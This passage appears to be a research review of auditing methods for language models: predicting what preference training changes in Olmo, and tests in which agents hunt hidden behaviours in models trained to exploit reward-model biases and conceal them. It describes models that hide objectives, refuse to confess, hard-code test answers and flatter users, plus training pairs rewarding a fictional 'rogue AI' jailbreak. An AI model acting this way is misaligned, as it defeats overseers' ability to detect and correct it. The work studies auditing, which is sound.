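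A prediction took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the training. However, the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, and it is unclear whether someone who did not know the outcome would have picked the same value. Every example in the biased datasets came from a biased teacher, so a mixture with ordinary data would be harder to audit. The auditor must also think of the right question, since someone who asked only about favourite animals would learn nothing about Reagan.

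### Predicting what preference training will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched a preference dataset without naming a behaviour first. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and calls the approach *predictive data debugging*. The dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 pairs of responses that the non-profit institute Ai2 used to train its language model Olmo 3. Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, the training recipes and intermediate versions of the model. As Ai2 (2026) explains in its own account of the work, this allowed the researchers to change one part of the training and measure the effect. (Ai2 has an interest too, in showing the value of open data.)

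Olmo learns from these pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. For each pair, let Δ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the same change for the rejected response. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant, so it makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

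The search for what the pairs have in common works as follows:

1. Run a model that has not yet had preference training on both responses in every pair, and use an SAE to list the features active in each.
2. Merge features that tend to be active together into concepts, such as refusing a request.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which response people or models preferred.
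4. For each group and concept, compute u, the share of pairs in which the concept appears only in the chosen response minus the share in which it appears only in the rejected one. (The actual calculation does this for each feature and takes the average.)
5. Subtract the value of u in the rest of the dataset, and keep the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Suppose that in 10% of the pairs about illegal requests, only the chosen response refuses, and in 40%, only the rejected one does. Then u, the first share minus the second, is −0.30. If u is 0.05 in the rest of the dataset, the difference is −0.35, and the predicted effect of training is fewer refusals of such requests. Subtracting u for the rest of the dataset matters because chosen responses may be longer in general, which makes almost any concept more likely to appear in them.

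A language model then describes each group and concept in words. The search doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but a person must still decide which results are undesirable. A second version starts from the prompts and looks for concepts that training would promote only in response to certain kinds of request.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) for the search by responses and 58% for the search by prompts. These figures are for Llama, not Olmo.

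The 90% is less surprising than it sounds because DPO trains a model to write more like the chosen responses, the test prompts came from Dolci, and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post announcing the work, argues that this approach is better than having a language model read the dataset, because that relies on guessing what the trained model will learn. The R² does not test that argument, which would require comparing these predictions with a language model's.

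### Weaker refusals in Olmo

One prediction was that preference training would weaken the model's refusals, and it did in Olmo and two Llama models. Bhalla and colleagues attributed this to pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. In one, the user asked the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the chosen response played along.

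To find such pairs throughout the dataset, they fitted a concept direction for refusal by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction, then ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the chosen one did. This step required naming refusal in advance, unlike the original discovery.

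They then retrained the models with changes to the learning signal. One change deleted the top-ranked 5% of pairs. Another, called *reward shaping*, kept all the pairs but changed the loss to

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses and λ is negative. The strength with which a pair pulls on the model is σ(−m), where m is the sum inside the brackets. At the start of training Δ = 0, so without the correction every pair has a pull of 0.5. Take λ = −2 and a pair in which the rejected response refuses, with s⁺ − s⁻ = −1.5. Then m = 3 and the pull drops to 0.05. In the opposite case, where the chosen response refuses, it rises to 0.95.

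| Model | Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Before DPO | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9 |
| | 5% of pairs deleted | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3 |
| | Reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Before DPO | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 14.3% | 100% | 69.8 |
| | 5% of pairs deleted | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8 |
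| | Reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9 |

The results for the larger model are more convincing because the researchers ran only one setting of each method on it, while for the smaller model they tried several and reported the best. Deleting 5% of the pairs cut the larger model's harmful responses by almost two thirds and lowered its capability score by about one point.

Retraining shows that the deleted pairs affect refusals, but not that they explain the whole decline. After retraining, both models gave fewer harmful responses than they had before DPO. Deleting the pairs in which a refusal lost leaves those in which a refusal won, so the remaining data favour refusing more than the original data did. The table also shows that the models answered more harmless requests after DPO, which suggests that DPO made them more compliant in general. Ai2 therefore writes that the researchers traced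 "part of the regression" to these pairs.

A third kind of change, *inoculation prompting*, adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt so that the model doesn't have to learn the trait as a general habit. It did not consistently improve refusals, though it had worked in an earlier experiment with planted traits, one of which was a habit of bringing up goblins. The researchers built the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so the paper's experiment tested only how to remove the habit. Goodfire's post nevertheless cites it as proof that its method can find a known fault.

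### Behaviours nobody had thought to test

Developers routinely test refusals, so they would probably have noticed the decline without this method. But the search by prompts also turned up habits that no one would have written a test for. In one group of pairs, the user asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the fish nearby die. The chosen responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. The group has about 780 pairs, or about 0.3% of Dolci. Someone who read 1,000 random pairs would find about three from this group and probably not consider them significant.

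Other groups rewarded praising users who asked confused physics questions, linking to supposed sources on sensitive topics, and showing familiarity with the benchmarks used to test models. Scores on a general sycophancy test hardly changed after DPO, so the test would have missed the praise in physics answers.

Finding these groups may not have required the model's own activations. The pond stories are so alike that a method based on text embeddings, such as the one by Movva and colleagues, might have found them too. Activations should help more with data like the lists of numbers, where there is nothing in the text to group by, but Bhalla and colleagues did not try their search on such data.

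Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent each habit in Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 test prompts for each.

| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that did not work (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise in physics answers (scale of 1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Features of the pond stories (scale of 1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

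Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and it was small. The researchers had deleted all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link, yet the model still produced nearly ten times as many false links as before DPO. Deleting the whole group of pond stories did not help; the score rose slightly, to 3.91.

A group of pairs can therefore closely match a new habit without being its main cause. For the pond stories, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the previous stage's training data. They suggest that the model had already learned to write such stories during that stage, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward fan fiction in general, then strengthened the habit.

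## Tests in which auditors get the data, the internals or neither

Researchers can measure how often a method finds a hidden flaw only if they know what the flaw is. They therefore deliberately train a test model to have a hidden behaviour, give auditors different tools, and count how often the auditors find it. Anthropic has used one such model for the most direct comparison so far between searching the training data and reading the activations.

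### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the test model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some of the biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others are dangerous, such as a dislike of responses that tell the user to see a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

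An auditor who asks for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate, but to succeed, the auditor has to find the common cause of this and the model's other odd behaviours: the model has learned about errors in reward models and exploits them.

Anthropic first gave the model to four human teams, and three of them found the cause. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so in July 2025 the company reported results with AI agents, which start afresh each time. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning (*semantic search*) and examine activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Under realistic conditions, the agent found the cause in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

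Boyer (2025) writes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on this work, that the combining agent starts from ten reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 75% of the time. The combining agent therefore probably had a correct report in many of the runs it failed.

Anthropic also varied the agent's tools. Marks (2025) reports in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that semantic search and interpretability tools seemed to help most. Boyer adds that the agent seemed to need one of these two kinds of tool, and that the highest success rate in any condition was 44%.

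### Why the autoencoder may have worked as a search engine

Anthropic had trained the SAE on the test model's own training data, including the invented documents. The agents failed when they got an SAE trained without those documents, so the results above may not put data search and interpretability on an equal footing.

If an SAE's training text contains many documents about reward-model biases, one of its features may represent that subject, and the texts that activate it most will probably be those documents. An agent that reads them to interpret the feature has then indirectly found the data that reveals the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They also point out that an SAE may have no feature for a concept that is rare in its training text, or one that the model formed by combining information from many documents.

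*Retrieval is Enough* offers some support for the objection. It gives an agent a database of activations, each stored with the text that produced it, but no SAE or other trained interpretability tool. The agent retrieves examples, forms a hypothesis and tests it with linear probes. This agent did better at discovering and detecting concepts than activation oracles and agents with SAEs. The result suggests that looking up relevant texts can replace much of what the trained tools do, although the lookup still requires the model's activations.

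### The 2026 comparison

For their own test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on general text without the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published test. The auditor could chat with the test model, and they gave it different combinations of the SAE, the NLA and a search of the training data.

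| Data the agent could search | Without SAE or NLA | With the SAE | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable improvement | Some runs succeeded |
| Pretraining corpus only | Search worked well | No reliable improvement | No improvement |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Less success than with the pretraining corpus alone | No reliable improvement | More success |

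In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations throughout the response. Some of these descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, identified the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. In a separate check, some descriptions named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question such as what the model's hidden goal was.

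When the agent could search only the pretraining corpus, it often looked for "reward model" or a similar term and found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help and may have distracted the agent. When the agent had all the data, it did worse because it assumed that the problem came from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and searched mainly the data from those stages. The invented documents were still available, so telling the agent to search the pretraining corpus as well might have removed much of the NLA's advantage in this condition.

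The success without any training data depended on choosing the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the reward-model terms. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

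It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The part of the NLA that writes descriptions started as a copy of the test model, so it had learned from the invented documents too. It might detect chocolate in the activations and supply the Oxford study from its training. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, assuming those NLAs also started from the test model. A clearer test would start the NLA from a version of Haiku that had never trained on the documents. The source of the answer matters less to an auditor who only wants a lead to follow up.

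The grading rules also changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the 2025 rules gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports, then made no further changes. The new clause seems reasonable, but a report can now succeed without finding any of the documents. The success rates also can't be compared with those from 2025, which came from a different agent.

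The NLA mainly helped the agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of separate biases they found. Unintended cues in an ordinary model would correspond to these separate biases, such as the preference for chocolate, so the test offers little evidence that an NLA helps find more cues.

### An open copy of the test model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the test model with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They trained it on the same invented documents. They then sampled several responses to each prompt, counted the biases each response exploited, and used direct preference optimization to favour the responses with the highest counts. In a final round, they trained the model not to reveal its objective. Automated questioning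 often produced confessions before this round but almost never afterwards.

The researchers left five biases out of the preference training to test whether the model would act on them anyway, and it did so more often after that training than before. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of separate habits. Another test supported this less strongly. It put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new preference and attributed it to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow the preference when the article attributed it to reward models. In the Haiku version, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. It is therefore less certain that the Llama model has a single hidden objective for an auditor to find.

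Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the copy with a publicly available SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They looked at the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active when the model exploited several different biases, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging users to vote. It was also active on passages in the invented documents that mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases. An SAE can therefore have a feature connected with the hidden objective without having been trained on the documents.

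But this feature would have been hard to interpret without knowing the answer. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning, so someone labelling it from those examples would have little reason to think of reward models. The researchers did not test this with auditors who didn't know the answer, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped. In the 2026 comparison, agents with a general SAE found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

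### AuditBench

Because a single test model may happen to suit one method, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, again based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained both models in each pair not to confess, using a stronger method on one than on the other.

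In AuditBench, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. None of the tool sets included a search of the training data, so AuditBench compares reading a model's internals with questioning the model, but does not test data inspection.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
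|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three special prompting techniques, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same techniques, automated | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures are from the full paper. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best automated tools.

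In the automated versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the test model and returned all the answers. The agent rarely did this well by itself, and it never used one of the techniques in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying more prompts, and more varied ones.

Tools that read or alter activations gave mixed results. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, the five tools of this type raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, average success was about 34% with or without them. On models with the stronger training, agents' average success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools.

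The SAE and the activation oracle analysed responses to 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The agents in the NLA test could partly avoid this problem by eliciting a bias and then reading the activations from that response.

Still, the activations were sometimes useful. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. The agent asked about policy after seeing SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the automated prompting tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

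Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped. One of the automated prompting tools got the model to write messages like the user messages in its training data, and in some of them the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent had no access to the training data, but the model had reproduced enough of it to expose the cue.

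### Evidence that agents did not use

Some tools produced the right evidence but did not help agents reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcript summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

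Misleading evidence also hindered the audits. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents then spent their time investigating those faults. A tool that scores well in isolation therefore may not improve an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its results may matter less as agents become more capable.

The averages also depend heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose. With chat alone, the agent detected strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. In a comment on Marks's post, Fabien Roger predicts that a given method will often succeed on a particular test model either almost always or almost never. If so, knowing which behaviours a method can find is more useful than knowing whether it raises the average from 50% to 60%.

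### What planted behaviours can show about natural cues

Planting a behaviour lets researchers calculate a success rate, but it can make data inspection look too easy. In AuditBench, half the conversations used to instil a behaviour demonstrate it, so someone who read ten at random would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing no example. The pond stories in Dolci, by contrast, made up about 0.3% of the preference pairs. Marks notes a similar weakness in the Haiku test model, because an auditor who finds one of the invented documents immediately understands most of what is wrong.

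The invented documents may also make it easier to find the cause in the activations, because they taught the model a name and an explanation for its behaviour. OpenAI's models were probably not trained on any document explaining that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured goblins. An NLA applied to such a model might describe goblins or playfulness without revealing that a reward had encouraged them. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

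Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect because of how researchers add them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

In another respect, the tests are harder than looking for an ordinary unintended cue, because the researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas the goblin habit was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also commented on Marks's post, is concerned instead that the tests are too easy. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes questioning them very effective, and he does not expect it to work on the future systems that worry him most. His objection is about models that deliberately hide their aims, so it has less force for cues that a model picks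 up by accident and has no reason to conceal.

Marks recommends testing auditors on natural flaws that came to light after a model's release. His examples are reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Such a test would show whether auditors can find the known flaws, but nobody has a complete list of the models' other flaws. The test also requires an auditing agent that hasn't already read about the known flaws.

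### Who can run these tests

Only Anthropic can repeat the 2026 comparison on the original model, because doing so requires Haiku 3.5's weights and training data. Outsiders usually cannot get either for a commercial model, so they can only question the model. Even some of AuditBench's prompting techniques require more control over the input than an ordinary chat service offers.

For models with public weights, outsiders can read the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and several trained NLAs. Training an NLA from scratch takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Developers who publish a model's weights often keep its training data private, so outsiders may still be unable to compare NLAs with data search.

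The open copy of the Haiku test model and the AuditBench models come with their weights and the data used to train in their hidden behaviours. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up study, has already used the open copy. An outside group could therefore add data search to AuditBench's tools and compare it with the SAE and the activation oracle on all 56 models.
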